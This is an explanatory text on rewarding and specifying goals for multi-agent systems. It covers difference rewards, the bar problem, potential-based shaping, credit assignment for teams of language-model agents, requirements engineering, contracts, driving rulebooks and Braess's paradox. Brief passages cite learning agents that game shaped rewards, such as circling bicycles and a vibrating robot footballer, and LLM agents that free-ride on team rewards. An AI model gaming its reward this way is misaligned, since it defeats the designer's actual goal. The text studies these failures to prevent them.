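| Visitors | Value of the night | Equal share | Change due to the last visitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.173 | 0.435 | +0.119 |
| 6 | 2.207 | 0.368 | +0.034 |
| 7 | 2.180 | 0.311 | −0.027 |
| 8 | 2.109 | 0.264 | −0.071 |
| 24 | 0.440 | 0.018 | −0.058 |

A seventh visitor lowers the value of the night from 2.207 to 2.180 but still receives an equal share of 0.311. If that visitor would otherwise have gone on an extremely crowded night and received almost nothing, switching nights raises their own reward but lowers G, so equal shares are not factored.

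If individual rewards add up to the team score G, any change that benefits every agent must also benefit the team. Wolpert and colleagues warn that this is the wrong condition for judging whether the rewards are safe. Each agent changes its behavior when doing so benefits itself, whether or not the other agents benefit.

If each night's score is divided equally among its visitors, each agent on a night with y visitors receives exp(−y/6). This share falls as the crowd grows, so every agent prefers the least crowded night and attendance evens out. With 168 agents, that puts 24 on each of the seven nights, for a total score of about 3.08. The best arrangement puts six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh, for a total of about 13.24. Equal shares would undo that arrangement, because each of the 132 would receive more by moving to a night with six agents.

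### Paying for the difference

The last column of the table is the *difference reward*, the team score minus the score the team would have had without this agent's contribution:

Dᵢ(z) = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ),

where z₋ᵢ is the joint action with agent i's part removed. It is factored for a simple reason. If only agent i changes its action, from z to z′, then z₋ᵢ stays the same, so the subtracted term cancels and Dᵢ(z) − Dᵢ(z′) = G(z) − G(z′). Nothing in this argument depends on what the designer subtracts, as long as agent i can't influence it.

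Subtraction usually improves learnability. The agent's own action changes Dᵢ by exactly as much as it changes G, but much of what the others do affects both terms of Dᵢ equally and cancels. *Adaptive Programming of Unconventional Nano-Architectures* explains this with the learnability ratio, which has the same numerator for Dᵢ as for G but should have a far smaller denominator. In the example with 168 random choices, everything the others do cancels, so the agent could compare its two actions after trying each once.

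Difference rewards work poorly for some team scores. If a convoy scores 1 when all ten trucks arrive and 0 otherwise, removing any one truck always makes the score 0, so each truck's difference reward equals the team score G and is just as hard to learn from. Redundant agents can instead receive no credit. If two robots photograph the same crater equally well and only the best picture counts, removing either one does not change the score, so both receive zero.

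The difference rewards also don't add up to G, although people usually talk about dividing credit. Six visitors on one night receive 0.034 each, about 0.206 in total, while the night is worth 2.207. This gap would matter to employees who live on their pay, but it doesn't matter to software agents because they don't spend their rewards.

A designer who wants the credits to add up to the team score can use the Shapley value, which *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the canonical starting point for allocating contributions. It averages an agent's added value over every order in which the team could have assembled. This takes a lot of computation because it involves scoring every possible subgroup, and ten agents already form 1,024 of them. The Shapley value may also give the wrong incentive, because fairness alone doesn't make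 a reward factored. Seven visitors on the same night are interchangeable, so each gets a seventh of 2.180, or 0.311, which is the same as the equal share. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) nonetheless trains teams of language-model agents with Shapley credit, and it may work well there.

### Wonderful life and aristocrat

Wolpert and his colleagues called their version of the difference reward the *wonderful life utility*, after Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees how his town would have fared if he had never been born. To compute it, the designer replaces the agent's action with a fixed one, called the clamp, and leaves everything else unchanged. In the bar example, the clamp is "attends no night". The clamp can even be an action the agent could never take. Wolpert and Tumer also use an average action, in which an agent with three options takes a third of each.

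With the clamp set to "absent", the method closely resembles what economists call endogenising an externality. A road toll does this by charging drivers for the delay they cause others.

The *aristocrat utility* instead subtracts the team's average score if the agent chose again at random from its own policy while the others' actions stayed fixed. Suppose six others have chosen Friday and five have chosen Saturday. Joining Friday changes G by −0.027 and joining Saturday changes it by +0.034, which are the wonderful life rewards. If the agent picks each night half the time, these rewards average about 0.003, and subtracting that average gives aristocrat rewards of −0.031 and +0.031. The gap between the two nights is still 0.062, but the rewards are now centred on zero, which generally makes them less noisy. Under fairly mild approximations, the aristocrat utility has the best learnability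 among rewards of the form "G minus something the agent cannot affect".

The aristocrat reward depends on the agent's policy, which changes as the agent learns from that reward, so the average has to be recalculated during learning. For example, once the agent has learned to choose Saturday nine times out of ten, the average rises to 0.028 and the same two choices earn −0.056 and +0.006. Wolpert and Tumer therefore suggest a clamp close to the agent's average action as a practical compromise. They report that it almost always gives a much better G than clamping to "absent".

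In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, Tumer and Wolpert gave each of 100 faulty measuring devices an agent that decided whether to include it. The goal was to bring the average error of the selected devices close to zero. Over 1,000 runs of 200 steps each, agents rewarded with aristocrat utility did best. Agents rewarded with G did worse than a simple central search that tried new selections and kept any improvement. With 1,000 devices, the aristocrat agents beat the search by a factor of up to twenty, and only they gained more from the larger set of devices than random selection did.

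### 168 agents and seven nights

The bar experiment used 168 agents, four times the number needed for six visitors on each of the seven nights. Every agent kept a running estimate of the reward for each night. After a visit, it moved that night's estimate towards the reward it had received. It chose its next night at random, favouring nights with high estimates, and this preference grew stronger over time. Wolpert and colleagues kept the learning settings the same and changed only the reward, which was G, an equal share or the wonderful life reward with an "absent" clamp.

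The experiment had two versions, each run 50 times per reward. All nights counted equally in one version, while only one night counted in the other, with a weight of seven.

| Reward | Total at week 2,000, all nights equal (typical run) | Weeks to converge, all nights equal | Weeks to converge, one night counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share | 3.25 | Never reaches the optimum | Never reaches the optimum |
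| G | 6.01 | 6,500 | 1,250 |
| Wonderful life | 13.05 | Fewer than 220 | About 250 |

The run with wonderful life rewards found the best arrangement, with 132 agents on one night. The equal-share run spread everyone evenly and came close to the 3.08 calculated above. When only one night counted, equal shares gave every agent a reason to attend it, so the group's total shrank as the agents learned.

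Agents rewarded with G eventually found the optimum, but with all nights equal it took them the equivalent of 125 years of weekly visits. The researchers estimated that the wonderful life reward was about 11 times as learnable as G. It also requires less information, since an agent needs to know the attendance only on the night it chose, not on all seven. When Wolpert and colleagues varied the number of agents in the one-night version, those rewarded with G did well in small groups and worse in large ones, while group size hardly affected those given the wonderful life reward.

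The bar problem is easier for this method than most real tasks are. Agents affect each other only through the size of the crowd, and G has no poor local optima. Unless six agents attend on each of six nights, at least one agent could raise G by switching nights.

Difference rewards can even do worse than selfish rewards. In *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014) had four agents explore a grid with four points of interest near the corners. The team's score counted only the best observation of each point, while a selfish agent was rewarded for everything it saw. The two rewards did equally well on a 10 by 10 grid, but the selfish agents did significantly better on a 100 by 100 grid. Agents seldom get in one another's way in this task, so a selfish reward does little harm and gives very clear feedback.

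### Hints that leave the goal alone

Even a factored reward may come too rarely to learn from. A robot that earns a point only on reaching a distant target may wander for a long time before it earns one. Designers therefore add *shaping* rewards, which are small rewards for progress, but these can teach the wrong behavior. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learning program for every moment it kept a simulated bicycle upright on the way to a destination, and it learned to ride in circles. Parr's lecture slides *Shaping* (2024) describe a robot footballer that received a bonus for getting the ball and learned to vibrate against it without trying to score.

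Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping without this danger. The designer gives every state s a *potential* Φ(s), a guess at how promising that state is, and pays the agent

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. A step towards a promising state earns a bonus, and a step back costs one. With γ = 1, a cyclist who rides in a circle pays back everything by the time the circle closes.

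The proof sums the added rewards over a whole run, which are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Every potential except the first cancels, so the total is −Φ(s₀). (In runs that end, the last state must have a potential of zero.) This total is the same for every policy that starts from s₀, so the best policy does not change. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of added reward may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the task.

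With several agents, there may be no single best policy to preserve, but Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged. If the other agents' policies are fixed, the same cancellation applies to the remaining agent, so its best responses stay the same. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) separately proved a similar result for games in which the agents' interests can differ.

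But shaping can change which equilibrium the agents reach, because it changes what they try first. Devlin and Kudenko showed this with a small game for two learners. The first agent can take a safe route, which gives a reward of 9, or a risky one, after which both agents must pick the same action. The reward is 10 for a match and -10 for a mismatch. The agents reached the best result in 72% of runs without shaping, in all runs with a helpful potential, and in none with a misleading one, which favoured the mismatch. The misled agents settled on the safe route and never on the mismatch, because the mismatch isn't an equilibrium and shaping could not make it one. When the researchers instead added a plain bonus of 30 for the mismatch, the agents learned to mismatch.

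Shaping preserves all the equilibria of the reward it is added to, including the bad ones. Adding a potential to equal shares at the bar would leave the even spread of 24 per night in equilibrium, so it makes more sense to add one to G or to a difference reward. Devlin and colleagues added potentials to difference rewards for 100 agents that chose among five sections of a beach, each scored like a night at the bar but with an optimum of seven visitors. With one potential, the agents converged 23.8 times as fast as with difference rewards alone. However, that potential assigned agents to sections by their identity numbers and more or less encoded the best arrangement, so its designers had already solved the problem. A potential that steered agents to slightly overcrowded sections made the final result worse.

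### From COMA to teams of language models

At the bar, anyone with the attendance figures can calculate what a night would have been worth with one visitor fewer. In most tasks nobody has such a formula. COMA, which Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, has the system learn an estimate instead. During training, a program called a critic sees everything and learns to predict the team's return Q from the situation and the joint action. Agent i's credit is the prediction for what it actually did, minus the average over its alternatives with the others' actions held fixed:

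Aᵢ = Q(z) − Σ πᵢ(a) · Q(a, z₋ᵢ), summed over the actions a that agent i could have taken.

This is in effect the aristocrat utility with a learned Q in place of G. The critic is needed only in training, and the deployed agents act on their own observations. However, the number of joint actions the critic has to evaluate grows as fast with team size as it does for a central controller. Later methods assume that Q splits into simpler parts, one per agent. This assumption makes Q easier to learn but can misrepresent tasks where the value of one agent's action depends on another's.

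Similar ideas are being used again for groups of language models that work together. Many training methods still give every agent the team reward, which encourages free-riding because an agent that contributes nothing gets the same reward as the one that solved the problem. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) estimates what the team would have achieved without a given agent. It uses shortcuts suited to the agents' roles because a full counterfactual estimate takes too much computation for long texts.

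*COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) addresses teams whose members act in a fixed order, each seeing what came before, so an agent's credit has to include its influence on those who act later. The method collects a batch of runs and fits a regression that scores each agent's action so that the scores add up approximately to the team reward. It then samples how the later agents would have continued after a different choice, which needs no extra runs in the real environment. In a simple test with 16 agents, the error in each agent's credit was 30 times smaller than with a method that gives every agent the team reward. With language models, the shortfall from the best achievable score over the course of training was 61% smaller than with that method on Python coding, and 17% smaller than with the best comparable alternative on science questions.

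A sum of individual scores can't represent every task. At the narrow passage, the total delay is 40 minutes if both cars enter, 10 if both wait and 1 if only one enters. In a batch where each car enters at random half the time, the total delay averages 20.5 minutes when car A enters and 5.5 when it waits. An additive model therefore credits car A for waiting even when car B is also waiting and car A should enter. Deshmukh and colleagues add terms for pairs of agents to handle such cases.

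With a team of language models, unlike a team of robots, a designer can replace one message and rerun everything after it, provided the transcript contains everything that affects what happens next. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) argues that this lets designers carry out the comparison that COMA could only estimate. Designers can't do this once an agent has emailed a customer or moved a real object. Other recent methods use a language model to assign credit. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes one in which the model reads the whole conversation and assesses each agent's part, and another in which it writes the credit function.

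### What the designer has to supply

All of these methods require a team score G, which a designer with only a rough goal doesn't have. Measuring a week's actual score isn't enough to calculate a difference reward, because the designer also needs the score the team would have had that week if the agent had been absent or acted differently. One way to get that score is to rerun the system from altered starting conditions, but Wolpert notes in *Designing Agent Collectives For Systems With Markovian Dynamics* that this is often expensive.

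Clamping avoids the rerun by changing only the agent's action in the record. This works as long as the others would have behaved much the same without the agent. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer deliberately broke that assumption in a companion study, *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. They gave each "leader" at the bar two followers who always went on the same night, and chose the scores to cause as much trouble as possible. The wonderful life reward removed the leader but left the followers where they were. Because the leader's choice had determined the followers' night, the subtracted term now depended on that choice, and the proof of factoredness no longer applied. The team score started low and got worse.

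To fix this, the researchers had the system group agents whose choices were correlated and give each group a shared reward. Performance then quickly rose to the optimum. However, they had told the system in advance that every group had three members, which real data wouldn't reveal. Devlin and colleagues make the related point that in some tasks with many steps, difference rewards must change the equilibria because they are not a form of potential-based shaping.

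Factored rewards also don't guarantee a good equilibrium. As Tumer and Wolpert point out, at an equilibrium of a factored system no agent can raise G by changing its action alone, but two agents might raise it by changing theirs together. In Devlin and Kudenko's game, both learners received the same reward, and without shaping they still missed the best result in 28% of runs. The cars at the narrow passage also still need a convention for who yields, because a factored reward ranks each car's options exactly as G does.

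The most serious risk is that G is the wrong objective, because better rewards then lead the agents to the wrong result sooner. In the bar problem, for example, maximising total enjoyment across the week gives 36 visitors a pleasant evening and crams 132 into a single night that is worth nothing to anyone. If the visitors were people, most designers would realise they had wanted something else, perhaps a rota or an option to stay at home. Agents reach this arrangement in about four years with wonderful life rewards, compared with 125 years when each agent is rewarded with G, so there is much less time for anyone to object.

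## Stating goals as rules, priorities and contracts

A designer who can't write a team score G may still know what must happen, what must never happen, and which goal matters more when two conflict. Software engineers have long worked from statements like these, because customers who order a train controller or an ambulance dispatching system rarely specify a number to maximise.

### From a system goal to one agent's job

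In goal-oriented requirements engineering, analysts start with an objective for a whole system, including its people and devices, and repeatedly work out how the system could achieve it. Van Lamsweerde (2001), in *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, describes the result as a graph in which goals branch into subgoals. Satisfying all the subgoals must be enough to satisfy the goal above them. Analysts stop splitting a goal once a single agent can take responsibility for it. A goal assigned to an agent in the new software becomes a requirement, while one assigned to a passenger or a pilot becomes an assumption, because the software can't enforce it.

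Altmann and colleagues' designer took a similar step in replacing F* with F₁ ∧ … ∧ F_N, but here the engineer is supposed to show that the subgoals imply the goal. Such a proof can still rest on a false belief about the world. In *Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration*, Letier and van Lamsweerde (2002) give the example of a plane whose reverse thrust should be enabled whenever it is moving on the runway. The autopilot can't sense that directly, so the engineer assumes that the plane is moving on the runway exactly when its wheels are turning. The engineer then makes a sensor responsible for sending pulses exactly when the wheels turn, and has the autopilot enable reverse thrust when it receives pulses. If the plane aquaplanes on a wet runway, its wheels don't turn. The sensor correctly sends no pulses and the autopilot correctly leaves reverse thrust disabled, even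 though the plane is moving on the runway. Because the faulty assumption was written down, a reviewer could have questioned it.

The autopilot's original goal was not *realizable*. A goal is realizable by an agent if, given what the agent can observe and control, it could be built so that its possible behaviours are exactly those the goal allows. Letier and van Lamsweerde prove that a goal is unrealizable if and only if at least one of five conditions holds.

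| Why the agent can't realize the goal | Example | A possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| It can't observe something the goal mentions | Dispatching software can't see where an ambulance really is | Use a stored position, and make another agent keep it accurate |
| It can't control something the goal constrains | The software can't make a crew drive off | Have the software issue an order and the crew carry it out |
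| The goal depends on the future, or on the same instant | A controller must have the doors shut whenever the train is moving | Require shut doors if the train was moving a moment earlier |
| Outside events can make the goal impossible | No ambulance is free near the incident | Always keep one free nearby, or allow an exception |
| The goal has no deadline | An ambulance must set off "eventually" | Add a time limit |

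The word "exactly" in the definition rules out meeting a goal by forbidding much more than the goal does. For example, a controller that can't read the water level in a mine could guarantee that the pump runs at high water by never switching it off. The 3-kilowatt limit on the charging robots achieves its guarantee in the same way.

The test also explains why the goal "car A stays out whenever car B is in" is dangerous at the narrow passage. It has the same fault as the train-door goal. Car A can respond only to where car B was a moment ago, so both cars can enter if both see an empty passage.

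Letier and van Lamsweerde tried their method on the London Ambulance Service. Their goal was that within three minutes of an urgent call, the service should mobilise an ambulance that could reach the incident within another 11 minutes. The dispatching software can't realize this goal for three of the reasons in the table. They split the goal several times, until a control assistant had to record the incident, the software had to choose an ambulance from stored positions, and the crew had to set off. The software can realize this smaller task. But the splitting also produced the subgoal that every location always has a free ambulance within 11 minutes, which is the responsibility of whoever funds the ambulances.

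### Goals met by degrees

Goals such as "good security" or "a comfortable ride" have no clear point at which an engineer could call them achieved. Requirements engineers call these *soft goals*, and say that a design *satisfices* one when the result is within acceptable limits. *The NFR Framework in Action*, a textbook chapter on designing for qualities such as speed and security, uses the example of a credit-card system. The developer splits "secure accounts" into integrity, confidentiality and availability, then splits integrity into completeness and accuracy, marks accuracy as a priority, and records which design choices help or hurt each goal.

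A soft goal is the closest engineering equivalent of a rough goal, since both leave open how much is enough. Drawing the graph reveals some conflicts early, but it can't help with cases nobody foresaw. The developer still decides whether each soft goal has been achieved well enough.

In a later paper, *Reasoning about Partial Goal Satisfaction for Requirements and Design Engineering*, Letier and van Lamsweerde (2004) prefer measurable quantities to scores that simply replace the plus and minus signs in such a graph. If "fast intervention" is said to be satisfied to degree 0.7, nobody can check the number, even after the system is running, because it doesn't describe anything in the world. For the ambulances, the measurable quantity is the time from the first report to the first arrival, with government targets of 8 minutes in 50% of cases and 14 minutes in 95%.

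The choice of quantity still matters. Suppose one service answers nine calls in 4 minutes each and a tenth in 40, while another answers all ten in 12 minutes each. The first has the better average, 7.6 minutes against 12, but meets the 14-minute limit on only 90% of calls, while the second always meets it. Letier and van Lamsweerde warn that wrong objectives can lead to wrong decisions, and the designer cannot calculate which of these services the public would prefer.

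### Always and eventually

Some goals are sharper than this and mainly need a precise statement about time. *Temporal logic* provides one with a few symbols. □ means "at every moment from now on" and ◇ means "at some moment from now on", while ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". For the narrow passage, a designer could write:

- Safety: □ ¬(A is in the passage ∧ B is in the passage)
- Progress: ◇(A has passed) ∧ ◇(B has passed)

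The safety formula is "never both in the passage", and the progress formula is "each eventually passes". If both cars stop outside and stay there, they satisfy the safety formula, because neither is ever in the passage, but violate the progress formula, because neither ever passes. A designer who writes down only the safety formula therefore allows this outcome.

The formulas also differ in whether an observer can detect a violation. The safety formula is violated at a definite moment, but even a wait of several hours doesn't prove a violation of the other formula, because the cars might still go. This is why the table above includes a missing deadline. Writing ◇≤5 for "within five minutes" fixes the problem, because an observer can detect the failure once five minutes have passed.

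But a deadline doesn't make the goal realizable by one car. Car A can't pass within five minutes if car B has broken down in the passage. At most, car A can guarantee that it will pass within five minutes provided that car B leaves the passage free.

### Promises with conditions

A promise of that form is called an assume-guarantee contract, or *contract* for short. It states what a component will do as long as the others meet stated assumptions. If the contracts fit together, an engineer can check each component separately and draw a conclusion about the whole system.

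*Contract-based Design and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Temporal Requirements* (Dewes and Dimitrova, 2025) extends the idea to goals that agents can satisfy partly. In its example, two vehicles can carry goods to a construction site and a third supplies a video feed. After every call, the video vehicle and at least one carrier must arrive within two time steps. This shared requirement counts for half the total score, and each vehicle's own goal counts for a sixth. A carrier's own goal is worth 1 if it gets regular breaks at its base and never travels in bad weather, ½ if it gets the breaks but does travel in bad weather, and 0 if it stops getting the breaks.

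Suppose the calls and the bad weather never stop. The best possible total is then 5/6, and the vehicles can reach it in several ways. The carriers can share the work, which leaves each with ½ for its own goal. Or one can do all the trips and get 0 while the other stays at base and gets 1. The totals are equal, so the score doesn't settle who drives through the storm. The contract has to settle it, in these steps:

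1. For every sequence of calls and weather, find the highest total that the team could reach. The team must reach it. (Dewes and Dimitrova call this "good-enough" satisfaction, although it is really the best possible.)
2. For each such total, list the permitted ways to divide it among the shared requirement and the vehicles' own goals. The designer might permit only the equal split.
3. Give each agent an assumption about the others and a guarantee of its own. The carriers, for instance, assume that the video vehicle always responds. Taken together, the other agents' guarantees must imply each agent's assumption.
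4. Check each agent alone. While the others behave in a way that leaves a permitted division within reach, it must deliver its part and keep its guarantee. If they put every permitted division out of reach, it must do as well as it can on its own goal. If they break its assumption, it owes nothing.

Dewes and Dimitrova prove that a team whose members all pass the check in step 4 satisfies the overall specification. This rules out failures like that of the charging robots, where every robot met its own specification but the circuit tripped and the team failed to meet the overall one. They also prove the converse, that every team that satisfies the overall specification has a contract all its members satisfy. The converse is less useful than it sounds, because in the proof's contract each agent's guarantee is simply its complete program.

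The model also requires every agent to observe everything the other agents output, as well as every call and weather warning, which no car on a public road can do. The shared requirement must be a safety property. The narrow passage fits this pattern if "never both in the passage" is the shared requirement and "I eventually pass" is each car's own goal.

They tested a prototype on six small systems of three to six agents. Checking the contracts took 329 seconds for the delivery vehicles, while a direct check of the whole system did not finish within its 30-minute limit. The direct check was faster on three of the other five systems. Contracts save the most work when one agent changes, because an engineer can check the new version against the old contract. This took 24 seconds for the delivery vehicles. But even relaxing one agent's goal can make the old contract out of date. If one carrier's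 goal no longer includes avoiding bad weather, a contract that sends the other into the storm no longer gives the best total.

### When each waits for the other

Suppose car A's contract is "if B eventually passes, I will eventually pass", and car B's is the same with the names swapped. Both cars keep their contracts if both pass, but also if neither ever moves, because then neither contract's condition is met. The contracts are circular, and in this case they don't guarantee that either car will pass.

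Circular promises are harmless for safety, provided that each promise about the next moment depends only on what has happened so far. Suppose two cars start on their own sides of the road, and each promises to stay there at the next moment as long as the other has done so up to now. If either car ever crossed, there would be a first moment when it happened. Both cars would have kept to their sides until then, so any car that crossed at that moment would have broken its promise. If both cars keep their promises, neither ever crosses. Dewes and Dimitrova's proof uses much the same step-by-step argument. It relies on assumptions and guarantees that are safety properties, and on agents whose output at each step depends only on what they saw earlier.

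The same argument doesn't work for "eventually", because there is no first moment at which a car has failed to pass eventually. At least one car's guarantee must not depend on the other car's progress. A convention can again provide this, written as a pair of contracts. Car A guarantees that it will enter within ten seconds of finding the passage free, and car B guarantees that it will wait until car A is through. Both cars then get through.

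### Which rule to break

Contracts and formulas don't help much when a car can't obey all its rules at once. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to handle this, developed at the self-driving car company nuTonomy. The method doesn't forbid any outcome, because sometimes every available outcome is bad and the car still has to choose one.

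In a rulebook, each rule is a measure of violation, with 0 for full compliance. The choice of measure determines what the car does once it can't comply. If a speed limit of 45 km/h scores 0 for obeying and 1 for any breach, a car that has had to break it once can't improve its score by slowing down. If the rule measures the time spent above the limit, the car scores better by getting back under it sooner. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a collision still brakes as hard as it can.

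The designer then ranks the rules, but doesn't have to rank every pair. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. For example, a car might have an obstacle ahead and four possible paths.

| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary | Passes too close | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
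| b | No | No | Yes | Longer than a |
| c | No | Yes | No | Longer than b |
| d | No | Yes | No | Longest |

Suppose "don't get blocked" ranks highest and "keep it short" lowest, with the lane rule and the clearance rule between them and unranked against each other. Path a is worse than all the others, and c is better than d because c is shorter. Paths b and c are incomparable, since b breaks the clearance rule and c breaks the lane rule, so the car's programmer may choose either. If a regulator later ranks the lane rule above the clearance rule, b becomes the best path. The opposite ranking makes c the best.

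A rulebook suits a rough goal because a designer can fill it in gradually. Censi and colleagues prove that three kinds of change never overturn a strict preference already in the rulebook: ranking two rules that were unranked, merging rules of equal rank in a suitable way, and adding a new rule below all the others. A company could start with an international rulebook and add local customs at the bottom. Adding a rule anywhere else can reverse earlier decisions. The published examples are simplified and, as Censi and colleagues note, aren't nuTonomy's actual specification.

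One of their rulebooks has two rules about collisions, and avoiding collisions that are the car's own fault takes priority over avoiding those that others cause. If the car must either hit an object in its lane or swerve into an oncoming vehicle, it hits the object. They say this "fully captures" a model called *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*. That seems overstated, because ranking collisions by fault only helps if somebody has defined fault.

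### A safe distance, in metres

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, define fault through distances and required responses. For two cars in one lane, they consider the worst case. The front car brakes as hard as it can. The rear car keeps accelerating during its response time and only then brakes, at no less than some minimum rate. The gap is safe if the cars still don't touch. With rear speed v_r, front speed v_f, response time ρ, greatest acceleration a, the rear car's minimum braking b_min and the front car's maximum braking b_max, the smallest safe gap is

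d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max),

or zero if this comes out negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

In this example, two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and the illustrative values are 1 second for ρ, 2 m/s² for a, 4 m/s² for b_min and 8 m/s² for b_max. The rear car travels 20 + 1 = 21 metres before it brakes and reaches 22 metres per second. It then needs 22²/8 = 60.5 metres to stop, while the front car needs 20²/16 = 25. The safe gap is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. If the rear car commits to braking at 6 m/s² or more, the gap shrinks to about 36 metres.

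When the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car must brake at the stated minimum rate or harder after its response time. This rule is a contract between strangers in which the rear car assumes that the car ahead won't brake harder than b_max, and guarantees its own response in return. If the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops almost at once, the assumption fails, and the rear car needs a gap of about 81.5 metres but has only 56.5.

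A rule like this can also leave a car stuck. Suppose a car on a slip road has reached 20 metres per second and must join traffic moving at the same speed. With the cautious values above, it needs 56.5 metres in front and 56.5 behind, plus its own length. If the human drivers in that lane leave two-second gaps, they are 40 metres apart, so the car can't merge until somebody makes room. Less cautious values would help it merge but assume better brakes or quicker reactions.

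### Relying on what others want

It is often impossible to prove that a car will behave well whatever other drivers do, because an oncoming driver could park in the passage. *As Soon as Possible but Rationally* (Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin, 2024) studies a weaker requirement, that a system work whenever the other agents pursue their own goals. This is useful because a designer may be unable to model exactly how a person or a sophisticated robot behaves, but may know what it is trying to achieve. *Rational verification* checks whether a given system meets the requirement, and *rational synthesis* looks for a system that does.

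In their model, the system announces its policy and sticks to it. The other agents then respond, each trying to reach a target at the lowest cost. If they act independently, their response counts as rational when it is a Nash equilibrium. If they cooperate, they choose a *Pareto-optimal* outcome, meaning that no other outcome would lower one agent's cost without raising another's. The verifier checks that the system's cost stays below a limit in every rational response. The computation is hard in either case, and Bruyère and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm can always decide if a suitable policy exists against two or more independent agents.

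The narrow passage shows why the weaker demand is useful. Suppose car A announces that it will wait for car B. If B could do anything, both cars might wait. But if B acts to minimise its own delay, it enters at once and A loses one minute. The designer can do better by announcing that A will always enter, because B's best response is then to wait and A loses no time.

That second policy depends heavily on B's goal being right. Suppose a share q of drivers enter regardless, because they missed the announcement or don't care about the delay. Car A's average delay under "always enter" is then 20q minutes. Under "always wait" it is one minute, since every other driver enters. Waiting is therefore better if more than one driver in twenty enters regardless. If car B's designer has done the same calculation and also announced "always enter", both cars lose 20 minutes.

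The gain is therefore real, but it depends on how well the designer knows the other agents, whose goals can be misjudged. A van driver who seems to want to get through may be looking for a house number. A reasonable compromise is to require the car to stay safe whatever the other vehicles are physically able to do, or as close to that as it can manage without standing still, and to rely on their goals only for progress. If the designer has misjudged the van driver, the car is then delayed by a few minutes.

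### What rules and scores leave open

A score ranks all outcomes, including those the designer never considered, and leaves the agents free to choose how to reach the best ones. This is useful for a learning agent, because its progress can always be measured. It also means that enough of one goal can make up for a loss on another. If a car loses 1 point per minute of delay and 1,000 for a scrape, it will accept a 0.5% risk of a scrape to save more than five minutes. Most passengers might agree with that, but they wouldn't if the 1,000 points were the penalty for hitting a cyclist. The car would still make the same trade, and nothing in the score would show that something was wrong.

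Under a strict ranking, no amount of time saved can justify breaking a higher rule. This protects the cyclist, but it causes stalemate when the higher rule measures something that never quite reaches zero. Suppose the top rule measures the chance of a collision and the rule below it measures delay. If entering the passage carries a one-in-a-million risk and waiting carries none, the car will wait indefinitely. The usual solution is to treat a small enough risk as zero, much as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety treats any gap above the minimum as safe. Somebody has to choose that threshold, and the choice implicitly trades safety against delay, as an explicit weight would.

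Rules also leave open every choice between outcomes that satisfy them equally. This freedom is useful for one car, as with the paths around the obstacle, but it can be the main difficulty for two, because each may choose a different acceptable outcome. Suppose both cars use a rulebook with "avoid collisions" at the top and "keep the total delay low" below it, and "A first" and "B first" tie. The designer can add a rule at the bottom that the car with the lower registration number should not have to wait. By Censi and colleagues' theorem, this can't disturb any strict preference already in place. The cars now have a single best outcome, and each can play its part without communicating with the other. But this works only if both cars use the same rulebook and can read each other's plates, so it would not work with the van driver at the other end, who has never seen the rulebook.

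## Choosing objectives for vehicles that share a road

A self-driving car shares the road with drivers who don't know its rules and mostly care about their own trips. Its designer has to decide what the car should optimise, both when it picks a route and when it interacts with nearby cars and pedestrians.

### A shortcut that makes everyone late

The shortest travel time is the obvious objective for choosing a route, but it can give poor results, as a small example shows. Every morning 4,000 drivers travel from a suburb to a city. The northern route crosses a bridge and then follows a motorway, while the southern route follows a different motorway and then crosses a different bridge. Each motorway always takes 45 minutes, and each bridge takes n/100 minutes when n cars use it. If the drivers split evenly, each bridge carries 2,000 cars and takes 20 minutes to cross, so every trip takes 65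 minutes.

The city then opens a free shortcut between the bridges, so short that it takes no time, and a driver can now cross both bridges and avoid both motorways. Even with all 4,000 cars on it, a bridge takes only 40 minutes, compared with 45 for a motorway. Every driver who minimises their own time therefore crosses both bridges, and the trip now takes 80 minutes. No driver can save time by switching alone, because going back to a motorway would make the trip 85 minutes. This is Braess's paradox, which the mathematician Dietrich Braess described in 1968. It is an interaction failure, since taking the shortcut would be the right choice for a car tested alone on empty roads.

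Suppose instead that each driver also counts the delay they cause others. One more car on a bridge with n cars delays each of the others by 1/100 of a minute, or n/100 minutes in total, which equals the driver's own crossing time. Each driver therefore counts a bridge crossing as 2n/100 minutes. This equals the motorway's 45 minutes when n is 2,250, which happens when 500 drivers take the shortcut and the rest split evenly between the old routes. The 500 arrive after 45 minutes and the other 3,500 after 67.5, so the average is about 64.7 minutes.

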